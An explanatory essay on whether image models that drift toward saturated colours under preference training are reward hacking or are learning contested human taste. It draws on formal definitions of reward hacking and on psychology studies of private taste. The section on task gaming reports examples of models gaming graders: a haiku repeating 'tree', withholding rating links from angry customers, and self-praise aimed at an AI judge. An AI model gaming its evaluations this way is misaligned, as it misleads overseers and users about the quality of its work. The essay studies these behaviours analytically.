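# Distinguishing reward hacking from legitimate satisfaction of contested aesthetic preferences

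## Training a model on people's judgements of taste

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning model's score rises during training but the quality its developers wanted to measure stays the same or gets worse. In arithmetic or chess, anyone can check for this because the results are clear. There is no such check for models that make pictures, stories or music. Developers train these models on people's judgements of what they like, and the output drifts toward whatever those people reward. The model may have learned what people enjoy, as the developers wanted, or it may have learned only how to raise its score. The two cases are hard to tell apart because people disagree about taste, and a person who picks one picture over another in five seconds may not stand by the choice a week later.

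### From choices to scores

Most developers use some form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys the method for language models, and image models are trained in much the same way. Developers start with a model that can already write or draw passably. They then show a rater (a person whose judgements train or evaluate the model) two outputs for the same prompt and record which one the rater picks. They ask for comparisons because nearly everyone can say which of two pictures of a harbour at dusk they prefer, even though few could paint the ideal one.

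*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the larger efforts of this kind, with 1.17 million image comparisons. Candidate raters first had to match professional artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 raters then judged each pair of images. Their instructions, given in the paper's supplement, were to weigh fineness of detail, artistry and aesthetics, among other things, and to "choose the one you prefer".

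A pile of choices is not yet something a model can train on. The standard way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every output a score r and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A and B have equal scores, each has a one-half chance of being chosen. If 70 percent of raters choose A, the gap r_A − r_B must be ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Adding ten points to both scores would leave the gap unchanged so, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can reveal only differences between scores. The gap is also the same whether every rater would choose A 70 percent of the time, or 70 percent of raters would always choose A and the rest would always choose B.

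Raters cannot score every picture a model will make, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public site where visitors compare outputs from different models without knowing which model made which.

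The reward model's scores add up over repeated changes. Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer a picture with slightly richer colour to the original, and the reward model has learned to add 0.85 for each further step of richness. After two steps, the picture scores about 1.7 higher than the original, and the formula predicts that 84 percent of raters would choose it. After five steps, the prediction is above 98 percent. Raters may well have turned against the colours by the third step, but the reward model could not have learned this unless its training data included such pictures.

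### From scores to a changed model

The last stage changes the generating model itself. Researchers call it the policy when they think of it as a way of choosing outputs, and training makes its high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward model's score is here a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward, which in matters of taste is itself in dispute. Because the stand-in is imperfect, developers usually hold the policy near the version they started from, the reference policy. In the form that Liu and colleagues give, training maximises

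average score − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's choices have moved from the old one's, and τ sets the price of moving.

The choice of τ affects how closely a model's output matches the spread of tastes among raters. The objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each output by exp(r/τ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose two pictures of harbours, A and B, are equally likely before training, and 70 percent of raters prefer A. With τ at 1, the trained policy makes A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, the same split as among the raters. With τ at 0.1, and the same raters and reward model, it makes B about once in 4,800 pictures. A style may therefore dominate a model's output because of a setting that the raters never saw.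 Real training runs, however, rarely reach the exact optimum.

One popular variant, direct preference optimisation, leaves out the separate reward model. It trains on pairs of outputs, raising the probability of the preferred output against the rejected one, again relative to the reference policy. In practice, training often still involves a reward model. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained image models this way in *Follow-Your-Preference*, but used reward models to choose the pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 candidates.

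### An image model whose colours deepen

In a hypothetical example, an image model is trained against a reward model that learned from raters' choices. Its first pictures of harbours are a little grey. After a few hundred steps, the water is bluer, the sky is warmer, and the reward score is higher. The score keeps rising as training continues, and by the end the model makes every dusk orange and every sea turquoise.

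*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports training the image model Janus-Pro on HPS, a score learned from human preferences. The pictures acquired vibrant backgrounds and striking colours, then became unrealistic and over-saturated. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in FLUX.1-dev, trained on the related score HPSv2. Both papers call this reward hacking. That may be right, but at least four explanations fit a picture that grows more saturated while its score rises. The reward model may give saturation more credit than raters would. Most raters may like it while some do not. Raters may like it at a glance and tire of it. Or they may like it and go on liking it, in which case the model has learned their preference correctly and the people who object to saturated pictures have a different taste.

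Reward models differ in which colours they score highly, which is some evidence that they can misjudge people's taste. Shen, Yuan and colleagues found that HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright, detailed, vivid images and that PickScore tends to do the opposite, although both were trained on hundreds of thousands of human choices. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) list a bias toward reddish tones in HPSv2, purple in PickScore and overexposure in ImageReward. When Wang and colleagues used another reward model, UnifiedReward, their pictures turned unnaturally dark. These scores can hardly all reflect a single human taste in colour accurately, but they might accurately reflect several, since different people rated different images for each model.

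While training their reward model, Ban and colleagues randomly altered the brightness, contrast and saturation of the images but kept the raters' original choices, which pushes the network to treat moderate changes in saturation as irrelevant. This precaution is sensible if a high score for saturation is an accident of the data, but it discards part of the raters' taste if they really do like saturated pictures.

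*Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images* (Reymond, Pelowski and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people like more saturated colours. The experimenters took 16 impressionist and expressionist paintings with muted palettes and raised the saturation by 50 to 80 percent. They then asked 72 psychology students and 75 students of art history or design to rate how much they liked each version, on a scale from 0 to 100. The psychology students' average rose from 46.5 to 49.4. The art students' average changed negligibly, from 49.8 to 49.2, and they found the more saturated versions more confusing. The public may therefore be divided about saturation, though the groups' responses differed by only about three points here. The experimenters also deliberately avoided garish colours, so their result can't be extended to the turquoise seas at the end of the training run.

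Reymond and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which viewers who knew more about art liked bright, highly saturated kitsch paintings less after half a second or six seconds than after a tenth of a second. *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, from the University of Leeds, describes a study in which people came to like Thomas Kinkade's paintings less after repeated exposure, and those of the Victorian painter John Everett Millais more. The study shows that an initial liking can fade, but not that saturation makes it fade, because Kinkade's work, which has a reputation as kitsch, differs from Millais's in far more than colour.

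By contrast, the psychology students in the saturation experiment gave fairly steady ratings. Their liking after a tenth of a second correlated at about 0.83 with their liking when viewing time was unlimited, and the extra time did not reliably change their average rating. But both ratings came from a single session of about half an hour, which is little time to tire of a style. On longer repetition, *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* cites some studies in which ratings fall with each showing and others in which exposure increases liking, and suggests that the task may explain the difference. In the studies where ratings fell, people judged the pictures repeatedly, whereas in those where liking grew, they saw the pictures first and judged them afterwards. A rater at work is closer to the first situation, and someone who regularly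 sees an image model's output without rating it is perhaps closer to the second.

### Where the chain can fail

Four links connect the policy to the people who will use it, and the explanations differ over which link, if any, has failed.

Training can push the policy harder than the reward model's scores warrant. In the method that Wang and colleagues examined, the policy makes a group of images for each prompt, and the training algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each image's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. When the images are similar, their scores are nearly identical and the standard deviation is tiny. An image that scores 0.01 above average in a group with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets the same push as one that scores a full point above average in a group with a standard deviation of one. A slight bias toward saturated images in the reward model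 then has a strong effect on the policy. Wang and colleagues replaced the scores with win rates from pairwise comparisons within the group, and the over-saturation went away. However, they also used a different reward model to make those comparisons, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the change in calculation.

The reward model in *HPSv3* matches human choices on 66.8 to 76.9 percent of pairs in three test sets, and on 85.4 percent in a fourth. Part of the shortfall arises because raters disagree with each other. Shen, Li and colleagues cite agreement among raters of 65.7 percent for one well-known data set and 59.7 percent for another. More data helps but does not close the gap between the reward model and the raters. When Ban and colleagues trained the image model FLUX.2-dev on their Arena reward model alone, with its 5 million votes, the score kept climbing while the quality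 of the pictures levelled off and then declined. The best version from that run beat the original model in 50.7 percent of comparisons according to one AI judge and in 41.7 percent according to another.

People can also disagree with a reward model's score. Shen, Li and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with an existing method, DanceGRPO, and its average HPS score rose from 0.289 to 0.297, but the share of images that human evaluators rated excellent overall fell from 5.3 to 3.7 percent. The evaluators were trained annotators who graded single images on four criteria, whereas HPS learned from people's choices between two images. The share may therefore have fallen because HPS predicts those choices badly, or because the choices themselves differ from careful grading.

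That second possibility concerns how well raters' choices reflect their considered judgement. Raters choose quickly. Two sample records in the supplement to *HPSv3* show average answering times of 9.6 and 5.7 seconds, with single answers as fast as one second, though the records mention spotting synthetic images and may not be typical of judgements of liking. A choice between two pictures side by side may also depend more on which one draws attention than on taste. Laeng, Øvervoll and Ala-Pettersen (2025), in *Original art paintings are chosen over their “color-rotated” versions*, altered the colour contrast of abstract paintings by 15 percent and showed each next to its original. Viewers tended to choose the picture with higher contrast, and they also looked at it longer. In another experiment, viewers chose original paintings over versions with shifted hues, which have less colour contrast,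 but did not rate the originals higher when they saw each picture alone. Laeng and colleagues suspect that the more conspicuous picture captures attention and that viewers who are forced to choose then pick it, even if they like both equally. They concede that comparison may instead be a more sensitive measure than separate ratings. Colour contrast is not the same as saturation, but the concern still applies because nearly all the training data consists of forced choices.

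A reward model that accurately copies its raters can also copy their biases. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that raters lean toward images with attractive faces and that several reward models built on human preferences do too. ImageReward shows less of this lean, and its raters were instructed to give personal or aesthetic preference the least weight. The wording of the instructions therefore probably shaped the taste that the model learned.

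The last link is between the raters and the users. Of the raters behind *HPSv3*, 89 percent were between 18 and 40 years old. All of them had passed a test that measured their agreement with artists, which may have excluded people whose tastes were stable but different from the artists'. Of the pairs that these raters judged, Ma and colleagues kept for training only those on which confidence in the raters' verdict exceeded 95 percent. This makes the data cleaner but removes the pairs that split the raters. If those pairs included saturated harbours, the reward model's score for a saturated harbour is an extrapolation from pictures about which people agreed.

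## Reward hacking and the true reward it presupposes

Two of the research teams in the previous section called their over-saturated pictures reward hacking. Formal definitions of the term can't settle whether they were right on their own, because they all compare the proxy reward with a true reward that someone has to specify first. This is easy for a boat race, but there are several candidates for the true reward when the task is to colour a harbour at dusk, and whether a picture counts as reward hacking depends on which one is chosen.

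### A definition that treats both rewards alike

The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J₁(π) be the average reward that a policy π earns under one reward function, and J₂(π) its average under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

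J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that moving from π to π′ raises one average and lowers the other. If the set contains no such pair, the reward functions are unhackable. A tie under one of them does not count as a reversal.

Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen, its reward and the owner's are unhackable, because no switch from one set of rooms to another raises one total while lowering the other. If it earns a point for the attic only, they are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns the robot more than cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner would rather have the two rooms clean. The owner's reward is clearly the true one in this example, because the house belongs to the owner.

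Two people's tastes can each be a hackable proxy for the other's. Suppose an image model has a muted version that makes only grey harbours and a vivid version that makes only richly coloured ones. On a ten-point scale, Ana gives the grey harbours 3 and the rich ones 7, while Ben gives them 8 and 2. If Ben's taste is the true reward and a developer trains the muted model on Ana's ratings, the model turns vivid. Its score rises from 3 to 7 while the true reward falls from 8 to 2, which looks like a textbook hack. The same happens if Ana's taste is the true reward and the developer trains the vivid model on Ben's ratings. The model turns muted, its score rises from 2 to 8, and the true reward falls from 7 to 3.

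This happens because the definition is symmetric. Swapping π and π′ swaps the two inequalities, and nothing in the formula marks either reward function as the true one. Applying the definition to Ana and Ben shows that they disagree, but not which of them is right. Skalse and colleagues call the symmetry counter-intuitive and consider breaking it by counting only sequences of policies along which the proxy reward rises, as it does in training. That changes nothing, because one can always order the two disputed policies so that the proxy reward rises.

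Almost any two tastes meet the definition of a hackable pair. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent or at least one of them is trivial. Reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, and a reward function is trivial if every policy earns the same reward under it. (A stochastic policy picks its outputs with certain probabilities, as image models do.) The theorem also covers any smaller set of policies that leaves room to adjust the probabilities a little in every direction, such as all policies with close to the highest possible proxy reward.

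Two people can rank every picture in the same order and still form a hackable pair. Suppose Ana rates grey, natural and rich harbours 3, 4 and 7, while a third person, Cleo, rates them 3, 7 and 8. Compare a model that always makes natural harbours with one that makes grey harbours half the time and rich ones the other half. Ana's average ratings for the two models are 4 and 5, and Cleo's are 7 and 5.5, so Ana prefers the mixture and Cleo does not. Such reversals are ruled out only if the gaps between Cleo's ratings are in the same proportions as the gaps between Ana's, which seems unlikely for any two people.

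The theorem does not hold for finite sets of policies. If a developer only has to choose among three finished models, one always grey, one always natural and one always rich, Ana and Cleo will agree fully. But training can adjust the probabilities by arbitrarily small amounts, so this exception is little help while a model is still changing.

However, Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable pair is far from guaranteed to lead to hacking, because training may never reach the policies that the two rewards rank in opposite order. They suggest that later definitions could ignore reversals that reduce the true reward by less than some amount, or weigh reversals by how likely training is to encounter them. Either change would bring the definition closer to what happens in practice, but would not help identify the true reward.

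### Better or worse than the starting point

In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw says of reward hacking that "you kind of know it when you see it". The example is a racing game in which a boat keeps crashing into a wall to collect points instead of finishing its laps. This test doesn't help much with taste, since two people can judge the same orange dusk differently.

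The formal version, from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, has two parts. One concerns what may count as a proxy at all. Training a model on the exact negative of the true reward would certainly lower the true reward, but Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this reward hacking, because such a score was never a reasonable stand-in. They therefore require the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward across the outputs of the reference policy. The other part sets a threshold. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy did:

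J(π, true reward) < J(π_ref, true reward)

Average vehicle speed, for example, is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. A policy that controls some of the cars and maximises average speed learns to block the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic fast but leaves other drivers waiting indefinitely.

This definition is asymmetric because it matters which reward the policy was optimised for, but someone still has to name the true reward. Suppose a reference model makes pictures of harbours in grey, natural and rich colours equally often, and never in turquoise. The reward model gives grey pictures 1 point, natural 2, rich 3 and turquoise 4. After training, the model makes only turquoise ones. The table applies the definition to this shift under four different true rewards, using invented ratings. The developer in the last row wants pictures that look like photographs.

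| True reward | Grey | Natural | Rich | Average before training | Turquoise (after training) | Correlation with the score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rater | 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 0.94 | Not hacking |
| Cleo | 3 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.94 | Hacking |
| Ben | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | −1 | Not covered: the score is no proxy |
| Developer | 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0.76 | Hacking |

The model, the pictures and the training run are the same in every row. Cleo rates every picture from the reference model exactly one point higher than the average rater does, so no number of ratings of those pictures could reveal that the two will disagree about turquoise. Ben loses four points, as Cleo does, but the definition does not cover him because his taste was negatively correlated with the score from the start. The correlation requirement makes sense for a designer who chose the proxy with some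 goal in mind, but it makes less sense for Ben, who had no say in the choice.

The two definitions can disagree even when everyone accepts the same true reward. The average rater gives rich harbours 7 and turquoise ones 6, so a model that had stopped at rich would have pleased this rater more. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the score and the average rater's taste are hackable. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, no hacking took place, because 6 is still better than the 5 from which the model started. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, give a reason to want a threshold like Laidlaw and colleagues'. They argue that comparing an outcome with the best possible one cannot distinguish a harmful result from one that is merely suboptimal, and they measure harm against the value people would get if no agent were deployed.

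Laidlaw and colleagues faced the problem of the true reward when they tested their definition on language models. Nobody could write down the true reward for a good answer, so they used a large reward model in its place and a smaller one as the proxy. Unrestrained training on the proxy lowered the average score assigned by the larger model from 16.37 to 9.16. They did not train a policy on the larger model directly because they found that, with enough training, a policy could hack this "true" reward too. To reach that conclusion, they must have judged the reward by some further standard, presumably their own reading of the text.

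*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows algebraically how the true reward affects whether a result counts as reward hacking. It considers training on the sum of a reward for correct answers and a reward for short ones. Suppose that no answer is both short and correct, that short answers always earn their reward, and that attempts at a correct answer succeed half the time. In the paper's analysis, training then leads to short answers only. If the true reward counts only correctness, this is hacking, because attempts at a correct answer would earn 0.5 on average and short answers earn 0. If the true reward gives correctness a weight of 0.6 and brevity 0.4, this is not hacking, because the attempts would earn 0.3 on average and short answers earn 0.4. Few people would defend those weights for arithmetic, but people can reasonably disagree about how much striking colour should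 count relative to realism in pictures.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking more directly, as a case where an output's proxy reward greatly exceeds its true reward. The paper treats human feedback as possibly noisy, inconsistent or dependent on context, which would make the difference between Ana and Ben error around a single true value. The definition also requires the two rewards to share a scale. Comparisons fix only the differences between scores, so whether a learned score "greatly exceeds" the true reward depends on an arbitrary constant.

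### Exploiting a training reward and cheating on a task

Researchers also use the term for two different kinds of behaviour, which Ariana Azarbal separates in *Confusion around the term reward hacking*. In misspecified-reward exploitation, a model in training earns a high reward through a strategy that its developers would not have wanted to reward. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task stated in its prompt. In one of Azarbal's examples of task gaming, a model is asked for a haiku about nature and told that the grade will depend on syllable structure and the number of nature-related words. The model writes the word "tree" five times as its first line.

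*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) similarly distinguishes reward hacking in training from specification gaming after deployment. In one of its tests, a customer-service model has to send every customer a link for rating its performance. The model games the task if it withholds the link from angry customers more often than from friendly ones. The two behaviours are probably related. In each of the four pairs of open models compared, the version with further reasoning training gamed its tasks more often, by 32 to 170 percent. But either can occur without the other. Training can reinforce flattery, or overuse of a word like "genuinely", without the model cheating on any stated task, and models can learn task gaming from documents about reward hacking.

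If drift in taste is hacking at all, it is misspecified-reward exploitation. A user who asks for a harbour at dusk has set no rule about saturation for the model to get around. Training makes an image model's high-scoring pictures more likely even if the model has no representation of the score. Nobody can diagnose the exploit from a picture alone, since Azarbal describes it as a joint property of the model, the reward that trained it and the true reward. The same orange dusk might come from a model that exploited a reward model or from one whose user asked for orange.

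Task gaming can still occur in creative work when the prompt includes how the work will be graded. If a model is told that an AI judge will grade its story, it might write in the story that the story deserves a high score. Such cases are easier to classify because we can ask the user whether they wanted that. For exploitation in training, Azarbal refers to a true reward only "to the extent" that it can be defined well, and it is unclear how well it can be defined for taste.

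### Without a true reward, nothing is a hack

One response is to drop the charge of hacking wherever taste is concerned. The argument goes:

1. A change in a model is reward hacking only if it raises the proxy reward and fails or harms the true reward.
2. People's tastes conflict, and no fact makes one person's taste the correct one.
3. So there is no true reward in matters of taste.
4. So no change in a model's style is reward hacking.

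The first premise fits the definitions above reasonably well. Anyone who thinks experts have better taste than other people will reject the second, but even if it is true, the third does not follow, because people who disagree about some pictures may agree about others. Laidlaw and colleagues mention language models that write nonsense after long training on a learned reward. Practically any reader would judge that nonsense a failure, so we don't need to decide whose taste is the true one.

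The argument also contains a plainer mistake, which is to treat a reward model as a taste when it is a prediction of what raters will choose. If the model scores turquoise harbours above rich ones, but raters who saw both would pick the rich ones, its prediction is factually wrong. A policy that raises its score this way exploits that error, whether or not anyone's taste is correct. A defender can reply that neither case is really a dispute about taste. That seems right, and the argument still has some force for harbours that many raters do like and others can't stand.

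### The developer's intention as the true reward

Most working definitions rely on what someone intended. DeepMind (2020) describes specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes reward hacking as pursuing an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly but is not the intended behaviour. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the agent in such cases often optimises the objective exactly as written, but the objective differs from what its designers had in mind.

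The argument behind these definitions assumes that a developer sets up a training reward for a purpose, and that something set up for a purpose fails when it does not serve that purpose. If both assumptions are true, the developer's purpose is the true reward, and the turquoise harbours are a hack exactly when the developer did not want them. This test gives a definite answer even where tastes conflict.

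It also suggests a remedy, which is to correct the proxy reward with human feedback. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) takes a person's unobservable objective as the ground truth. Its method trains a policy on the proxy reward, collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, and learns a correction that mainly lowers the scores of behaviour the proxy overrated. Cleo could use a method like this to lower the score for turquoise. But if Ana and Ben both gave preferences, their opposite choices would push the scores for muted and vivid pictures toward equality, even though neither of them thinks the two are equally good.

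However, the developer may have no intention about the point in dispute. Developers collect raters' choices because they cannot write down what makes a good picture, and if they intend only to make pictures that people like, the answer again depends on the raters. Marklund and colleagues assume that designers could in principle specify their own preferences, given enough time, and are uncertain only because they have not yet done the work. This assumption is fair for a robot that should not knock over vases, but less plausible for how orange a dusk should be, since a developer may form a view on that only after seeing the results. A verdict of hacking would then rest on a standard that did not exist during training.

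"Unintended" is also a poor guide in art. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as a hack if a model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly. Read literally, this would cover a model that stumbled on a beautiful style nobody had planned. Rogero's word "undesirable" avoids that result, but someone then has to decide what is desirable. By the first definition, if the developer intends turquoise, no hack has taken place even if every user hates it. A defender can accept this and say that the model served its maker well and its users badly. That use of "hack" is consistent, but it measures whether the developer controls the model rather than whether the model has learned what people like.

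### Settling for less than a true reward

Identifying reward hacking may not require a complete true reward. To call a drift a hack, one needs a standard that ranks the model after training below the model before it, and this standard can leave most other comparisons open. Some standards of this kind don't depend on settling whose taste is correct. For example, one could rank two models only when every plausible true reward ranks them the same way. If both claims hold, some drifts are hacks, some are correct learning, and the rest remain undecided. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues is consistent with this. It implies that two different tastes will rank some pair of policies differently, but a verdict on a drift only requires them to rank the models before and after training the same way.

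Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) use a formal standard like this in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They assume only that the true reward has a given positive correlation with the proxy under the reference policy, and they train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward function that meets this condition.

The harbour example shows how such an assumption can help. Suppose that a mild round of training changes the model's output from equal thirds to one-sixth grey, one-third natural and one-half rich. The average rater's mean rating rises from 5 to 5.8, Cleo's from 6 to 6.8 and the developer's from 6 to 6.7. They all gain because the training changed each kind's probability in proportion to how far its score was above or below the average. A change of that form must benefit anyone whose ratings correlate positively with the score, so we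 don't need to know which of them holds the true reward.

The reference model never made turquoise harbours, however, so the correlation puts no limit on how bad they could be in the worst case. Guarding against that worst case would have protected Cleo, but it would also have denied the average rater a style that this rater likes better than the old mixture. The reference model's outputs provide no way to tell a welcome new style from an exploit.

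The harder problem is who decides which tastes count as plausible. The mild round of training lowers Ben's mean rating from 5 to 4, and the guarantee doesn't cover him because his taste correlates negatively with the score. If the standard includes him, it rules out every change among grey, natural and rich harbours that raises the score, since his rating drops three points for every point the score gains. If it excludes everyone whose taste is inconvenient, the developer is in effect choosing the true reward again. Deciding which tastes count is still a smaller choice than picking one as correct, and a more open one, because a developer who states the condition also reveals that it excludes people like Ben.

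## Disagreement in taste and disagreement from noise

Ben's low rating for turquoise harbours may express a settled dislike, or he may have clicked without looking. The question of whether to count his taste arises only in the first case. One round of ratings can't show which case applies, however many people take part. If 70 percent of choices favour picture A over picture B, every rater may be undecided and pick A 70 percent of the time, or 70 percent of raters may firmly prefer A and the rest B. Either way, two raters chosen at random will agree 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Only having the same people judge the same pair again can distinguish the two, because decided raters will always repeat their choice, while undecided raters will repeat theirs 58 percent of the time.

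### Splitting a rating into parts

Psychologists apply the same idea to ratings on a scale. They treat each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + work's general appeal + this rater's response to this work + error

Ana gave grey harbours 3 and rich ones 7, while Ben gave grey ones 8 and rich ones 2. Both average 5, so neither is more generous overall. Grey harbours average 5.5 and rich ones 4.5, so general appeal moves each rating by only half a point. Each rating still differs from the average for its kind of harbour by 2.5 points, which could be personal response or error. If Ana and Ben give the same ratings a week later, the 2.5 points reflect a lasting difference between them, but if their new ratings bear no relation to the old ones, the difference was error.

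Even an attentive person's ratings will vary somewhat, so error includes more than carelessness. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* treats any rating as a random draw from a distribution of answers the person might have given.

With many raters and many works, a statistical model can estimate how much each part contributes to the variance of the ratings. The variance between works measures shared taste, on which raters agree. The variance of the interaction between rater and work measures private taste, the stable part of a person's ratings that departs from what others think of the same works. In 2006, Hönekopp combined the two in the beholder index:

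beholder index = interaction variance / (interaction variance + work variance)

The index is 0 if taste is entirely shared and 1 if it is entirely private. It leaves out differences in how high people's ratings are overall, which may only reflect how they use the scale. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* gives the example of one person who rates three images 1, 2 and 3 and another who rates them 5, 6 and 7. A second version of the index counts such differences as private taste, so its values are higher.

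The index also leaves out error, so occasional slips should not raise it. A rater who clicks at random throughout does raise it, because failing to respond to what everyone else likes is a stable difference. If a fifth of raters click at random and the rest agree perfectly, the index will be 0.2 instead of 0. Researchers therefore need to check both the index and how well raters agree with themselves.

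### Abstract paintings, faces and voices

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, tested 95 women aged 19 to 33, most of them psychology students in Vienna. Each woman rated 100 abstract paintings for liking and 100 men's faces for attractiveness on a seven-point scale, then rated them all again a week later. One group followed their own taste. The experimenters told the other group to ignore their own taste and rate each picture as they thought people in general would. The table shows the estimated variances, leaving out some small session effects.

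| Source of variance | Paintings, own taste | Paintings, others' taste | Faces, own taste | Faces, others' taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work (shared taste) | 0.460 | 0.453 | 1.179 | 1.432 |
| Rater × work (private taste) | 1.342 | 0.967 | 0.677 | 0.543 |
| Rater (generosity) | 0.380 | 0.273 | 0.260 | 0.173 |
| Error | 0.653 | 0.789 | 0.480 | 0.553 |
| Beholder index | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

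For women who followed their own taste in paintings, the index is 1.342 / (1.342 + 0.460), or 0.74, so private taste accounted for about three quarters of the repeatable variation in their judgments. For faces the index is 0.36, so shared taste accounted for more of the variation than private taste did.

Simple correlations lead to the same conclusion. Ratings of the paintings by two different women correlated at only about 0.2, while the same woman's ratings in the two sessions correlated at about 0.71. The variances in the table explain both figures. Two women's ratings share only the painting's general appeal, which accounts for 0.46 of a total variance of about 2.46 (excluding generosity), or 19 percent. The same woman's two ratings also share her private response to the painting, which raises the shared portion to 73 percent.

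Random clicking alone could not have produced this pattern. About three quarters of the women would have had to click at random to raise the index to 0.74, and average self-agreement across the whole group would then have been about 0.26. This is strong evidence against treating all disagreement about art as error around a single true value, which is how some work on reward hacking treats disagreement in human feedback generally. However, the evidence comes from women who were not experts and from abstract art, where one would expect taste to be most private.

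The index also depends on the choice of works. If the works are all alike, raters have little to agree about and the index rises. Leder and colleagues guarded against this by choosing a mix of paintings that people in a pilot study had liked and disliked. 16 nearly identical pictures of harbours from one image model would probably give a higher index than a varied collection of paintings.

The instruction to rate by other people's taste affected ratings of faces and paintings differently. For faces, the work variance rose from 1.179 to 1.432, which suggests that the women knew of a common standard and applied it. For paintings, it did not rise. The index fell because the women's private responses shrank, while error grew from 22.6 to 31.1 percent of the total variance. They seem to have set their own taste aside without finding a shared one to replace it. The two groups' average ratings correlated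 at 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for paintings. Developers who ask raters to give little weight to personal preference, as ImageReward's did, may therefore get more guesswork instead of more agreement, at least for pictures with no common standard.

Training in art might supply such a standard. In *Warm, lively, rough?*, Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020) asked 50 art history students and 50 psychology students to rate three abstract works, by Kandinsky, Miró and Winter, in two sessions at least two days apart. The index for liking was 0.81 among the art history students and 0.91 among the psychology students, which suggests slightly more agreement among the trained viewers. But no adequate significance test exists for the index, and it was 0.85 when the researchers repeated the study with 50 new lay people. Three works are also very few for estimating the variance between works, and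 these three were chosen to be fairly similar.

The students agreed much more about how the works looked than about whether they liked them. Across all 100 students, the index was 0.34 for how warm or cold a work appeared and 0.41 for how happy or sad it appeared, against 0.86 for liking. Ana and Ben might agree that a turquoise sea looks cheerful and still disagree about whether it makes the picture better.

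Taste in voices seems to be about as private as taste in abstract paintings, but ratings of voices are noisier. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, played 62 listeners 330 short performances by 22 singers, who sang the same melodies as lullabies, pop songs and opera arias and also spoke the words. The listeners rated everything twice, usually about a week apart. The index ranged from 0.59 to 0.75, while agreement between a listener's first and second ratings was only 0.49. Bruder and colleagues had expected taste to be most private for opera, because it is the most specialised style, but listeners agreed more about opera than about pop.

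### Reliable averages of private tastes

Researchers often report a high reliability coefficient for ratings, which is easy to mistake for agreement between raters. The usual coefficient, Cronbach's alpha, measures how well the average rating from one group would match the average from another group like it. If k raters correlate with each other at r on average, then approximately

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

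Alpha rises with the number of raters even if they agree no more closely, because private tastes and errors cancel out when many ratings are averaged. With 48 raters and a correlation of 0.2 between them, alpha is 0.92. Leder and colleagues report the same value for the paintings, in groups of about that size.

Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, included a case where people had no reason to agree. Ten students rated how much each of 200 faces resembled their own mother or father. For unfamiliar faces, the average correlation between raters was 0.08, yet alpha was 0.48. Kramer and colleagues note that with a correlation of 0.10 and 80 raters, alpha would reach 0.90. Each student had different parents in mind, so the low agreement was no sign of carelessness. Kramer and colleagues recommend comparing agreement between raters with each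 rater's agreement with herself, which sets an upper limit on how well others can be expected to agree with her.

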